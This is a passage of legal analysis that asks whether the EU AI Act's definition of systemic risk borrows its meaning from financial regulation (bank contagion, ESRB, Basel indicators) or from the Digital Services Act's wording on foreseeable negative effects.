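Under the *Joint Practical Guide*, the EU institutions' common drafting manual, drafters should keep terminology consistent within a law and with laws already in force, especially in the same field. They should use the same term for the same concept and avoid using one term for different concepts. A lawyer who wants to carry a meaning from one law to another can argue that the drafters presumably followed this guidance.

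The guide is not binding, and drafters do not always follow it. Article 3(65), for example, refers to the "Union market", while Annex XIII refers to the "internal market". The ESRB regulation and the DSA already used "systemic risk" for different things, so drafters who chose the term could not have been consistent with both laws. The guide therefore gives little help in deciding which of the two, if either, the drafters had in mind.

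The principle of legal certainty weighs against carrying a meaning from one EU law to another. This general principle of EU law requires that people be able to know their obligations, and it is strictest where a breach leads to a penalty. In *Könecke* (1984) the Court held that a penalty, even one that is not criminal, needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A provider that risks a large fine could fairly object if the Commission widened the provider's duties by relying on a ruling about online shops or app stores, made under a law that Article 3(65) does not mention.

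The objection from legal certainty has limits. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), an appeal by members of a heating-pipe cartel, the Court accepted that judges may clarify a rule gradually, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. Companies can be expected to take legal advice. In *ILVA*, the borrowed meaning of "undertaking" raised the ceiling on fines, but recital 150 had been in the published law all along, so no large company could claim surprise. The objection therefore seems strongest when a borrowed meaning widens a duty and the text does not announce the borrowing. It is weaker when the borrowed meaning narrows the duty.

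It also affects penalties for past conduct more than how a term will be read in future. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider only if it infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. If the Court adopted a surprising reading of "reach", a provider might escape a fine for earlier conduct but still have to follow that reading from then on.

### Five conditions for a transfer of meaning

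These cases, the drafting guide and the principle of legal certainty together suggest five conditions for reading a phrase in the AI Act as an older law uses it. The list is a synthesis that the Court has never laid down as a test, and a court could adopt the older law's meaning without applying it.

1. The wording is similar. A whole phrase in common is better evidence than a single shared term, and the likeness should hold in more than one language. Added or missing words need an explanation.

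2. There is evidence that the drafters borrowed deliberately. A reference in the law itself is the strongest kind, as with recital 150 of the GDPR. Official drafts come next, and resemblance and timing alone are weaker.

3. The two laws have a similar purpose and regulate a similar object. *Reha Training* shows that the purposes need not match exactly when the laws are closely linked. Without a link, a difference in what the laws regulate, such as a platform in one and a model in the other, becomes a serious obstacle.

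4. The phrase has a settled interpretation in the source law. "Undertaking" had one, built up over decades of competition cases. If no court has interpreted a phrase, or only the lower of the EU's two courts has, as with systemic risk under the DSA in *Amazon v Commission*, there is less to transfer. A meaning that was settled before 2024 also has an advantage, because the negotiators could have known of it.

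5. The AI Act contains no contrary sign. *UsedSoft* shows that general words in the later reader's own text can be enough. A definition, a recital or the structure of the Act's duties may all supply such a sign.

Some conditions matter more than others, and their weight varies from case to case. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, an express reference made up for the different purposes of privacy law and competition law. In the football case, recital 20 already linked the directives, so the Court did not ask which directive the phrase was copied from. The fifth condition differs from the others because a clear contrary sign can defeat a transfer even if the phrase fully meets the first four.

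Even when a phrase does not take its meaning from the older law, decisions under that law may still help to interpret it. In the dentist's case, the Court took relevant factors from its pub and hotel cases, and a provider or the Commission could use decisions under the DSA in the same way. The other side could then reply that an AI model is not a platform, without having to show that the legislature intended a different meaning.

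## "Systemic risk" and "propagated at scale": financial law

Central bankers had used the term "systemic risk" for some twenty years before the ESRB regulation defined it in EU law. They worried that one bank's failure could bring down others. In Article 3(65) of the AI Act, "propagated at scale" describes a different kind of spread, although a reader who knows the term "systemic risk" from finance will naturally take it to mean a cascade of failures. Finance does have a concept close to the one in the AI Act.

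### From central banks to EU law

The term "systemic risk" came from officials rather than from economic theory. *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports a search of EconLit, a database of economics literature. The earliest title it found containing "systemic risk" was that of a 1994 book review. The search missed at least one earlier title, a 1989 lecture on "systemic risks in capital markets" by Andrew Brimmer. Brimmer was a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, so his lecture is also consistent with the term coming from officials.

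An early official definition of systemic risk appears in the *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. The committee defined it as the risk that one institution's illiquidity or failure, and its resulting inability to pay on time, "will lead to the illiquidity or failure of other institutions". The report, usually called the Lamfalussy report after the committee's chairman, deals with netting, in which banks that owe each other money settle only the difference. If one bank owes another €100 million and is owed €90 million, only €10 million changes hands. Netting can reduce systemic risk by shrinking the sums at stake, but the committee warned that it can also increase the risk if it merely hides what banks owe or concentrates the danger in one place.

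Hacker and colleagues describe how the idea then entered EU law. A 1998 directive was meant to reduce systemic risk in payment and securities settlement systems, and the ESRB regulation followed after the 2008 financial crisis.

The definition in Article 2(c) of the ESRB regulation is broader than the Lamfalussy definition. It covers any risk of a financial disruption that could seriously harm the wider economy, however the disruption starts or spreads. A bank failure that causes other banks to fail would qualify, and so would a fall in property prices that hurts every bank at once.

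The definition, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2019/2176*, also states that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree". According to recital 6 of that regulation, the ESRB's work includes identifying risks to financial stability "regardless of their origin", and the recital mentions technological change as one source. A faulty AI service could therefore create systemic risk in the financial sense, but only if it threatened to disrupt the financial system.

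Academic definitions vary more. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", in contrast to breakdowns in single parts. They find three ideas behind the term. The first is a shock so large that it hits most of the economy at about the same time. The second is a chain reaction from bank to bank. The third is that one institution's failure makes investors suspicious of others that resemble it.

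Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, compares three definitions then in use and shows that they disagree about both the trigger and the result. He concludes that they share only the idea that a trigger event "causes a chain of bad economic consequences". He considers scarcer or more expensive capital the most serious direct consequence. Hacker and colleagues credit Schwarcz with another well-known definition, about "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets", but he was quoting an earlier article by Kaufman. Even after the 2008 crisis, Taylor (2010), in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, found the term as "vague and amorphous" as it had been when Kaufman and Scott wrote.

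### Three banks and one default

Contagion through a chain of loans depends on how much the banks have lent each other and how much capital each has. A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, which is the loss it can bear before it becomes insolvent. Kaufman and Scott note that a failure spreads along the chain only if the losses at each bank it reaches exceed that bank's capital.

Suppose Bank A has €4 million of capital, Bank B has €6 million and Bank C has €9 million. B has lent €10 million to A. C has lent €3 million to A and €12 million to B. A then loses €5 million on loans to property developers. For simplicity, assume that anyone who has lent to a failed bank gets nothing back.

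| Capital, in € million | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| A loses 5 on property loans | −1: A defaults | 6 | 9 |
| Round 1: A's lenders lose their money | Failed | 6 − 10 = −4: B defaults | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Round 2: B's lender loses its money | Failed | Failed | 6 − 12 = −6: C fails |

C had lent little to A and survived the first round comfortably. It failed because it had lent heavily to B, which had lent heavily to A. An initial loss of €5 million caused the failure of three banks that had €19 million of capital between them.

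Small changes in the numbers can stop the failures from spreading. If A's lenders recover 60% of their money, B loses €4 million instead of €10 million and stays solvent. C loses only €1.2 million, and only A fails. The failures would also have stopped if B had held more than €10 million of capital.

Kaufman and Scott doubt that such chains are common. They cite a simulation of lending between US banks in early 1998. Even when lenders lost 40% of what they had lent to the largest borrower, its failure brought down two to six other banks, which held less than 1% of all bank assets. No other bank failed when lenders lost 5%. When Continental Illinois collapsed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The US government protected all the creditors, but congressional staff later calculated that a loss of 60 cents on the dollar would have made only 27 of those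 banks insolvent.

This evidence predates the 2008 crisis. Schwarcz writes that bank failures during the Great Depression caused many otherwise solvent banks to default, whereas Kaufman and Scott see little evidence of this happening in the United States in any period.

Kaufman and Scott think trouble more often spreads through a shared weakness. When one bank fails, depositors and investors look for others with similar loans and withdraw their money before they know which are sound, even if those banks had lent nothing to the failed one.

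### How regulators identify an important bank

Bank regulators try to work out in advance whose failure would do the most damage. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), an international standard for bank supervisors, names five features that can make a bank too important to be allowed to fail:

- Size matters because a larger bank's failure causes larger losses.
- Interconnectedness concerns how much a bank owes to other financial institutions and how much they owe to it. In the example, B's loans from C were what carried the failure further.
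- Substitutability is the ease with which other firms could take over what the bank does. If one bank handles most of a country's payments, its customers have nowhere to go when it closes.
- Complexity makes a failed bank slower and more expensive to wind up, because nobody can quickly work out what it owns and owes.
- Cross-border activity spreads the damage to more countries and requires several national authorities to cooperate in a crisis.

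To score a bank, regulators divide its figure for each indicator by the total for a sample of large banks, so a bank with €300 billion of cross-border claims in a sample with €10 trillion has a share of 3%. The European Union's version of the method, in Regulation 1222/2014, uses a sample based on the 75 largest banks in the world. The Basel Committee (2025) published the latest totals in November 2025. Banks with high scores have to hold extra capital, which makes them less likely to fail and start a chain of failures.

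Annex XIII of the AI Act similarly lists criteria for classifying a model as one with systemic risk, but most of them describe the model itself, including its number of parameters, training data and level of autonomy. The numbers of business users and end users are the nearest equivalent to a bank's size. None of the criteria concerns how hard the model would be to replace or how many other services depend on it.

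A small, old model might run the appointment systems of every hospital in a country. A bank regulator would notice that the hospitals had no substitute for it, but under the AI Act the model might never come close to being classified as having systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues similarly argue that the threshold for training computation may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure.

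### One defect in many products

The ESRB's definition identifies the system that must be at risk of disruption, but Article 3(65) does not. Neither the Union market nor "society as a whole" clearly fills that role, because the definition requires only a significant impact on the market and lists society as one of several interests that a risk may harm. A risk to public health can qualify even if the health system is not at risk of breaking down.

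The kind of spread is different too. Suppose a provider releases an advanced model that writes software very well but often leaves a subtle weakness in login pages that lets attackers in without a password. Two hundred companies build the model into programming tools, and thousands of software firms use those tools. The weakness ends up in a hospital's patient portal, an online shop and a town's tax website, where people enter their data. An attacker who finds the weakness in one product can look for it in the others.

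Weaker models also write faulty code, so the provider could argue that the risk is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider several readings of those words and conclude that a risk is specific if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones. The login flaw might meet that test if, for example, programmers trusted the new model to write whole systems and stopped checking them.

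In the bank example, B harms C only because B has become insolvent. The companies that make the programming tools can pass on the weakness even when they are financially sound, so larger reserves would not stop their tools from producing the faulty login page. The spread stops only when somebody catches the flaw, perhaps in the provider's tests or in a security review at the hospital. The provider can then correct the model, but the faulty code stays in existing products until their owners replace it.

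The hospital's portal and the online shop have the same weakness because both depend indirectly on the same model, not because the portal infected the shop. Financial experts call this a common exposure. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific advisory committee, describes a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in which many small institutions are exposed to a large one at the centre but not to each other, so if the large one is in trouble, all the small ones are too.

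To illustrate dependence on a few suppliers, the report also gives an example from outside banking. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that brought down millions of Windows computers, each of which somebody had to repair by hand. The case is also a good example of what the last words of Article 3(65) describe, because one supplier's mistake reached companies in many industries through a product they all used.

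Hacker and colleagues call the spread of risk in the AI Act "vertical" because it passes from a model to the services and applications that companies build on it. They contrast this with the "horizontal" spread of risk among a platform's users, which the DSA addresses. Bank contagion looks more horizontal than vertical by that distinction, since banks lend to one another as equals.

The two kinds of spread can combine. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, an AI model built into the social network X, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent on a large scale. The ability to make such images passed from the model into a product, and the images could then spread among the network's users. The AI Act's definition clearly covers the first step, but it is less clear that reposting an image counts as propagation "across the value chain", because the person reposting it isn't building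 or supplying anything with the model.

The AI Act mentions something like contagion in one place, recital 110, which kept the negotiators' reference to a "chain reaction". The recital also mentions major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A cascade is therefore one example of a systemic risk under the AI Act, not a requirement for every such risk.

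### Whether the AI Act should follow finance

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act departs from the financial concept of systemic risk. In finance, he writes, the term refers to failures that arise inside a network of institutions and markets, where the collapse of one part disrupts the whole. In his account, the risks of general-purpose AI also arise outside the technology, from how models interact with the society that uses them, and include the erosion of democratic processes and the reinforcement of inequality. He adds that the financial version is well documented, notably in the 2008 crisis, whereas the AI version is still speculative and diffuse.

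Carey objects more broadly that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do. In his view, the term lets the companies that make the models decide much of what counts as systemic, even though it suggests that lawmakers have identified a definite danger.

Carey's contrast between internal and external risk is too sharp. Kaufman and Scott describe external shocks that set off trouble among banks, and the ESRB has to consider risks whatever their origin. The financial concept is distinctive because it concerns disruption to the financial system, wherever the shock comes from. Carey's conclusion still holds on that narrower ground, because an ESRB analyst always has to explain how the financial system would be disrupted, while a provider assessing its model under the AI Act does not have to explain anything equivalent.

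Hacker and colleagues agree that the two concepts differ but want to bring them closer. They object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of individual advanced models, whereas decades of research in finance and other fields have focused on how the parts of a system interact. A failure can become systemic when many institutions rely on one model, or when several models trained on similar data produce the same error at the same time. A failure can also become systemic when a platform amplifies a model's output, or when a court or a police force builds a model into its decisions. Only the first of these four cases fits easily into rules that require each provider to assess its own models.

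They would judge whether a risk is systemic by the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections allow it to cascade. They would also remove the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement of an impact on the Union market. They think the market requirement suits the financial origins of systemic risk better than it suits AI.

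Most of this is a proposal for changing the law. Hacker and colleagues accept, for instance, that the present text requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which rules out the more open reading they would prefer. A lawyer could cite their article to show that the definition is too narrow, but it would only weakly support the argument that the definition already has its financial meaning.

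The disagreement with Carey is partly about what a legal definition is for. Carey mainly worries that providers cannot tell in advance what the law requires of them. A test based on interactions between models, platforms and institutions would catch more of the dangers that concern Hacker and colleagues, but would be even harder for a single company to apply. The provider of the model with the login flaw can test its own model, but it can't easily find out whether a competitor's model has the same flaw, or how many hospitals have bought software from both.

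### The characteristics in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes systemic risk in more detail than the Act does. Hacker and colleagues report that an appendix separates essential characteristics of systemic risk from contributing ones. The three essential characteristics restate the main requirements of Article 3(65). The six contributing characteristics go further than the Act, and several are familiar from bank supervision.

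| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Nearest idea in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with what the model can do | None |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with how widely people use the model | A bank's size and connections |
| High velocity | The harm can develop faster than people can respond | The speed of bank runs and chain reactions |
| Compounding effects | One harm can set off or worsen others | Contagion |
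| Difficulty of reversal | The harm is hard or impossible to undo | A partial likeness: lasting economic damage |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause very great harm | A modest shock with large effects |

Speed is among the closest matches. Kaufman and Scott write that chain reactions among banks frighten people partly because of their "lightning speed", which leaves other banks no time to protect themselves. Reversibility is a weaker match, because a published recipe for a dangerous pathogen cannot be taken back in the way a bank run can sometimes be reversed. In Kaufman and Scott's account, investors who panic and withdraw money from sound banks may return some or all of it once they work out which banks were really in danger.

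These similarities have limited legal weight. Experts drafted the Code after the AI Act had become law, so its wording is poor evidence of what the lawmakers meant. The Code also puts less emphasis on spread than the Lamfalussy committee did, which defined systemic risk entirely as the spread of failure from one institution to others. In the Code, compounding is only one factor that may strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, so a slow risk that sets off no other harm can still qualify.

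The Code also specifies four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. None of them is defined by the breakdown of a particular system. The login flaw doesn't clearly fall under any of the four, because cyber offence mainly concerns models that help attackers, and this model makes mistakes that attackers can exploit. The provider would have to consider it under the Code's more general process for identifying risks to safety, public security and the other interests in Article 3(65).

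### How financial experts apply their own concept to AI

The report by Cecchetti and colleagues shows what happens when people who work with the financial concept apply it to AI. Two of the four work at the ESRB, although the views are their own and not the ESRB's official position. They begin with the financial system and list five sources of systemic risk within it:

- Liquidity mismatches arise when a bank owes money that depositors can withdraw at once but has lent it out for years.
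- Common exposures arise when many institutions are vulnerable to the same event.
- Interconnectedness is the network of claims that carried the failure from A to C in the example.
- Lack of substitutability means dependence on very few suppliers of an essential service.
- Leverage, or heavy borrowing relative to an institution's own funds, makes both booms and busts more extreme.

The report then examines which features of AI could make each of the five sources of risk worse. It covers eleven existing features, such as speed and a tendency to produce false information, and two possible future ones, loss of control and complete human dependence on AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five sources. The small number of AI providers and the similarity of their models each contribute to four. These are judgements, and the report does not estimate the strength of any effect.

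If many banks rely on the same model, for instance, a flaw in it could make them all fail together. According to the paper, traditional stress tests, which examine what banks owe each other, do not capture this danger well. In another of the paper's examples, a model produces false information that leads many investors to take similar positions. When they discover the mistake, they all try to sell at once and prices collapse. The harm depends less on how advanced the model is than on how many investors trusted it and how much they had borrowed.

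The paper attributes the dangers it identifies to how companies and society choose to use AI, not to AI itself. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's definition, which requires a risk to be specific to a model's capabilities. Article 55 of the Act places duties directly on AI providers, whereas the paper suggests adjusting capital and liquidity requirements for financial institutions, strengthening the mechanisms that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and labelling financial products that use AI. EU authorities responsible for financial stability cannot regulate AI providers, because the providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU.

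Cecchetti and colleagues summarise the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk in an annex to their report. Yet they describe the Act as focused on protecting individuals and sheltering firms from legal liability, and they warn that current rules "may not go far enough in addressing systemic risk". This warning makes most sense if they think the Act means something different by "systemic risk" than they do.

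The two concepts can still apply to the same case. If dozens of banks used one of the most advanced models to manage their investments, a flaw in it could disrupt the financial system and have a significant impact on the Union market. The ESRB could use its powers under financial law to issue a warning about the banks' dependence on the model, and the Commission could use its powers under the AI Act to ask the provider whether it had assessed the risk.

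### Whether the financial meaning transfers

The evidence is against using the ESRB regulation's definition to interpret "systemic risk" in Article 3(65). In English, the two definitions share little more than the term itself, and in other languages even the terms match less closely. The ESRB's German name refers to *Systemrisiken*, while the German versions of both the AI Act and the DSA use *systemisches Risiko*. This small difference makes the DSA a slightly more likely source for the term.

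The best evidence of deliberate borrowing is the formula in the November 2023 draft, but the negotiators deleted it. The final AI Act does not refer to the financial definition, although EU lawmakers have adopted that definition by reference elsewhere. The European Union's *Article 22 General provisions on systemic risk*, from the regulation governing one of its financial supervisory authorities, requires the authority to consider systemic risk "as defined by Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010", the ESRB regulation.

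The two laws' different purposes are another reason against transferring the definition. A broad, flexible definition suits the ESRB because it needs to be able to look at any threat, but a provider that risks a fine needs to know from the definition what it must assess.

Financial law also has no fully settled meaning of "systemic risk" to transfer to the AI Act. The legal definition has existed since 2010, but it doesn't specify how a disruption must spread, and scholars have disagreed about that for decades. The Basel indicators are much more precise, but regulators designed them to rank banks. They cannot show what "propagated at scale" means for an AI model, which has no capital or debts.

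The AI Act's own wording is the strongest obstacle to applying the financial meaning here. Its definition begins with the capabilities of models, does not mention a system and ends with a value chain, so a court would have good reason to think that the lawmakers had a different concept in mind. In *UsedSoft*, the Court of Justice found a different intention on much weaker evidence. Under the five conditions, then, the financial meaning should not transfer, and the case for treating the shared term as more than a label is weak.

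The result matters most to a provider that wants to narrow its duties. An argument that its model poses no systemic risk because no failure would set off another, or because no system would collapse, would fail, since Article 3(65) requires neither a chain of failures nor a collapse. The principle of legal certainty would not bar that argument, because it mainly protects companies from unexpected duties. But the principle would count against the Commission if it relied on financial law to make a provider answer for failures that arise only when its model and several competitors' models go wrong together. That would extend the provider's duties beyond its own model on the basis of a law that the AI Act does not mention.

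Financial experience can still help with the facts, as the pub and hotel cases did in the dentist's case. The most useful idea is common exposure. To judge how far a defect could spread, the Commission could ask how many products depend on the model, whether their makers could switch to another one, and how quickly someone would notice it. In the case of the login flaw, the Commission would have to show that the weakness could reach a great many products, but not that a break-in at the hospital would bring down the online shop.

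## "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects": the Digital Services Act

The phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" has the best-documented origin of any in Article 3(65), because the DSA's version appeared in the same leaked text of December 2023. In the DSA, the phrase introduces three of the four categories of systemic risk. The AI Act follows it with a different list of interests and gives it a different role in the sentence, so the phrase may have a different meaning there.

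### Four categories and five interests

The DSA's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), give examples for most of the categories in Article 34(1). Examples of illegal content range from child sexual abuse material to counterfeit goods and illegally traded animals. Risks to fundamental rights can come from designs that exploit children's inexperience or from abusive complaints meant to silence someone. The recital on elections, civic discourse and public security is a single sentence with no examples. Hacker and colleagues attribute this to persistent disagreement among member states about platforms' responsibility for political speech. The last category covers gender-based violence, public health, minors and personal well-being, and its examples include health disinformation and interfaces that encourage addiction.

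| Item in DSA, Article 34(1) | In AI Act, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|
| (a) Dissemination of illegal content | Left out |
| (b) Fundamental rights, with seven examples | Kept, without the examples |
| (c) Civic discourse and electoral processes | Left out |
| (c) Public security | Kept |
| (d) Gender-based violence | Left out |
| (d) Public health | Kept |
| (d) Protection of minors | Left out |
| (d) A person's physical and mental well-being | Left out |
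| No counterpart | "safety" added |
| No counterpart | "the society as a whole" added |

Some of the omissions matter less than they seem to, because "fundamental rights" can cover children's rights, media freedom and consumer protection, which all appear in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Elections are only partly covered, because the Charter guarantees the right to vote in European and municipal elections but not in national ones. If a model helped someone keep voters away from a national election, a lawyer would have to rely on another right, on public security or on "the society as a whole".

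The AI Act's omission of illegal content makes the most difference. Under the DSA, the dissemination of illegal content is a systemic risk even if nobody shows a further effect on health or rights. An online marketplace must therefore assess the sale of counterfeit handbags. If the sellers use an AI model to write thousands of listings for those handbags, the Commission would have to identify an interest in Article 3(65) that the listings harm, or else rely on the model's reach.

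Recital 110 of the AI Act restores some of the DSA items missing from the definition. It mentions the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" and "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes". The second phrase covers most of what the DSA protects under elections and civic discourse. It is also closer to the DSA's wording than the definition is, since recital 82 of the DSA has the same words apart from "reasonably". Recital 110 does not mention minors or gender-based violence. A recital can help a court interpret the definition but cannot add a protected interest to it.

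Both additions have some parallel in the DSA. Recital 79 states that very large services strongly influence "safety online", and recital 99 mentions the systemic risks that they "present to society". But judging by the drafts, safety probably came from Parliament's position and the catch-all from the Presidency's. Safety also has a more physical meaning in the AI Act than in recital 79. It would cover, for instance, a model that gives a chemical plant the wrong instructions, even if no member of the public goes online.

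### Open and closed lists

The DSA uses the word "include" before its four categories of systemic risk, so the list is open, and a platform that has worked through all four may still have missed a risk. Article 3(65) of the AI Act has no such word before its five interests, so a provider could treat that list as complete.

Palumbo reads the catch-all as making the list open-ended and thinks it could cover even slow consequences such as unemployment and inequality, although proving that AI had caused them would be hard. Palumbo suggests looking for the limits of both lists in the EU's treaties and Charter. A court could then add an interest that those texts protect, such as sustainability, if the risk threatened a social system and not only particular people.

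This may make the catch-all, "the society as a whole", too wide. If it covered every serious harm, the four items before it would have no purpose, and courts usually avoid readings that make words redundant. The words "as a whole" suggest a harm that people suffer together, such as a general loss of trust in election results. On that reading, Article 3(65) covers election interference fairly easily, but it would cover a few hundred cases of compulsive chatbot use only if they also harmed public health or another listed interest.

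The list can also be narrow in practice even if it is open in law. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice's four specified risks cover fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under harmful manipulation. They doubt that discrimination will get much attention under the Code's general process for identifying other risks. Of the five interests, fundamental rights have the clearest counterpart in the DSA, yet the Code gives them less prominence than cyberattacks or weapons.

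### Effects as the risk and effects as a cause

In Article 34(1) of the DSA, the negative effects are themselves the systemic risks. One of "the following systemic risks" is "any actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights". Because "any" sets no minimum size, the platform must include even a small effect in its assessment. It may give that effect less attention, since the assessment must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

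Article 3(65) of the AI Act keeps the DSA's phrase on negative effects but drops the word "any", and it counts such effects only as a possible cause of a significant impact on the Union market. A small effect on privacy therefore falls outside the definition unless it leads to something much larger.

It is therefore risky to treat a DSA decision about "foreseeable negative effects" as settling a dispute under the AI Act. Suppose the Commission decides that a platform should have assessed how its design discourages some users from posting. The decision would show that the effect on free expression was foreseeable, but not that an equal effect from an AI model was large enough to make the risk systemic.

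### Where "reasonably" came from

Product-safety law is the oldest candidate for the source of "reasonably foreseeable". The EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, like the directive it replaced, defines a safe product by how it behaves under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Manufacturers therefore have to consider how customers will actually use a product, but not every absurd use. In the French text from IBF Solutions, recital 9 applies the same idea to professional products that end up with consumers, which may be dangerous when people use them in "conditions raisonnablement prévisibles".

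The AI Act also defines a related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under Article 3(13), this is use of an AI system contrary to its intended purpose, when that use may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The term was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so the negotiators had it in front of them throughout. However, it describes what people do with a system rather than the effects of a model, which are the subject of Article 3(65).

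Parliament's position of June 2023 is a closer match. It would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights" and several other interests. The provision covered the same kind of technology and already applied "reasonably foreseeable" to risks rather than conditions of use. Safety and fundamental rights also entered the definition in December 2023, together with the word "reasonably". The drafters most likely took the DSA's phrase and adjusted it to the wording Parliament had been using for such models. Parliament's wording probably drew partly on product-safety law, because the AI Act as a whole borrows heavily from that field.

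The effect of adding "reasonably" is less clear. Read literally, the DSA covers any effect that someone could have foreseen, even a lone researcher with an unusual theory. The AI Act requires that a provider could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect. But the DSA also requires platforms to identify risks "diligently", which suggests a similar standard of care, and a company that trains one of the world's most advanced models could hardly claim to be unaware of widely discussed dangers, so the two standards should seldom lead to different results.

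A provider could still cite "reasonably" as a sign that the legislature wanted a narrower duty, as the Court accepted for the words "in any form" in *UsedSoft*. That argument would be stronger if the word appeared only in Article 3(65), but similar wording occurs elsewhere in the AI Act, so it looks more like consistent drafting than a decision to depart from the DSA. Whatever the drafters' reason, a court would have good grounds to look first at how the AI Act uses "reasonably foreseeable".

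### The French and German versions

The resemblance between the two phrases survives in French but is much weaker in German.

| Language | DSA, Article 34(1) | AI Act, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|
| English | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
| French | "effet négatif réel ou prévisible" | "effets négatifs réels ou raisonnablement prévisibles" |
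| German, point (b) | "tatsächliche oder vorhersehbare nachteilige Auswirkungen" | "tatsächlicher oder vernünftigerweise vorhersehbarer negativer Folgen" |
| German, points (c) and (d) | "tatsächlichen oder absehbaren nachteiligen Auswirkungen" | As above |

The French versions differ only in grammatical number and in the added word for "reasonably". In German, the DSA has *nachteilige Auswirkungen* (adverse effects) and the AI Act has *negative Folgen* (negative consequences). A lawyer who read only the German texts would have little reason to suspect that one phrase came from the other.

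The German translators may have changed the noun only to avoid repetition, since Article 3(65) uses *Auswirkungen* for the "impact" on the Union market and they may not have wanted the same word for the effects that cause it. The German DSA isn't consistent either. The text on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's legal database, translates "foreseeable" as *vorhersehbar* in point (b) but as *absehbar* in points (c) and (d). The translators evidently treated it as an ordinary word, not a technical term.

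The negotiators worked mainly in English, so the German versions provide little evidence about whether they copied the phrase. The German versions are more relevant to whether the phrase's meaning in the Digital Services Act should carry over to the AI Act. An argument that relies on the two English phrases being almost identical is weaker if the German versions use two different expressions. The German text also shows why "safety" needs a meaning of its own. German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so the list contains *die Sicherheit* followed by *die öffentliche Sicherheit* (public security), and the first item would be pointless if it meant the same as the second.

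### What the DSA offers an interpreter

Under Recital 79 of the DSA, platforms assessing a negative effect should consider how severe and how probable the potential impact is. They could also consider whether it would affect many people, whether it might be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. Under Recital 80, illegal content may also be a significant systemic risk where it can spread "rapidly and widely" through accounts with a large following.

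Severity and probability add nothing to the AI Act, because Article 3(2) already defines risk as the combination of the two. The number of people affected and the difficulty of repair are more helpful. The difficulty of repair is close to the Code of Practice's "difficulty of reversal", so a provider or the Commission could cite recital 79 of the Digital Services Act to support a factor that AI experts had reached in a different way.

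Other parts of Articles 34 and 35 are too specific to platforms to be of much use. Article 34(2) requires a platform to consider its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising, terms and conditions and use of data. Most of these have no equivalent in a model that a company supplies to other businesses. Article 35 lists eleven possible measures against the risks, such as changing how the service ranks content or cooperating with organisations that flag illegal posts. One measure concerns AI-generated content, since a platform may have to label realistic fake images, audio and video. But this duty applies to the service that displays the fake, and it does not help determine when the model behind it poses a systemic risk.

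Article 35(2) requires the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission. The report identifies the "most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks that platforms have reported or other sources have revealed, and describes good practice in reducing them. The Board published the first report in November 2025. It can help show which platform harms were foreseeable after that date, because a company can hardly call a harm unforeseeable once a public report has described it as recurrent.

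The report is less useful for understanding the most serious risks the AI Act addresses. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon may cause one disaster or none, so a survey of recurring problems is unlikely to include that risk. The Board also cannot authoritatively interpret the DSA, let alone the AI Act.

The Commission's enforcement has so far shown more about how to assess a risk than about what makes it systemic. TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, and the Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the danger of addiction. In August 2024 the company made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu, an online marketplace, had assessed the risk of illegal products from general information about the industry instead of details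 about its own marketplace. Test purchases had included baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scrolling and autoplay, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spent on the app at night.

The Temu case adds little to what the AI Act already requires. By analogy, it suggests that an AI provider would be in a weak position if it assessed its model only from published tests of other companies' models, but Article 55 already requires the provider to evaluate its own model. A preliminary finding also only states the Commission's case, and the company may reply to it. These three cases mainly concerned the quality or timing of the assessment, not how foreseeable a harm has to be.

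The Commission has also issued guidelines under Article 35 on risks to elections. Palumbo observes that they contain no theory of what a systemic risk is, and that the Commission seems to assume everyone already knows.

### Severe harm and small audiences

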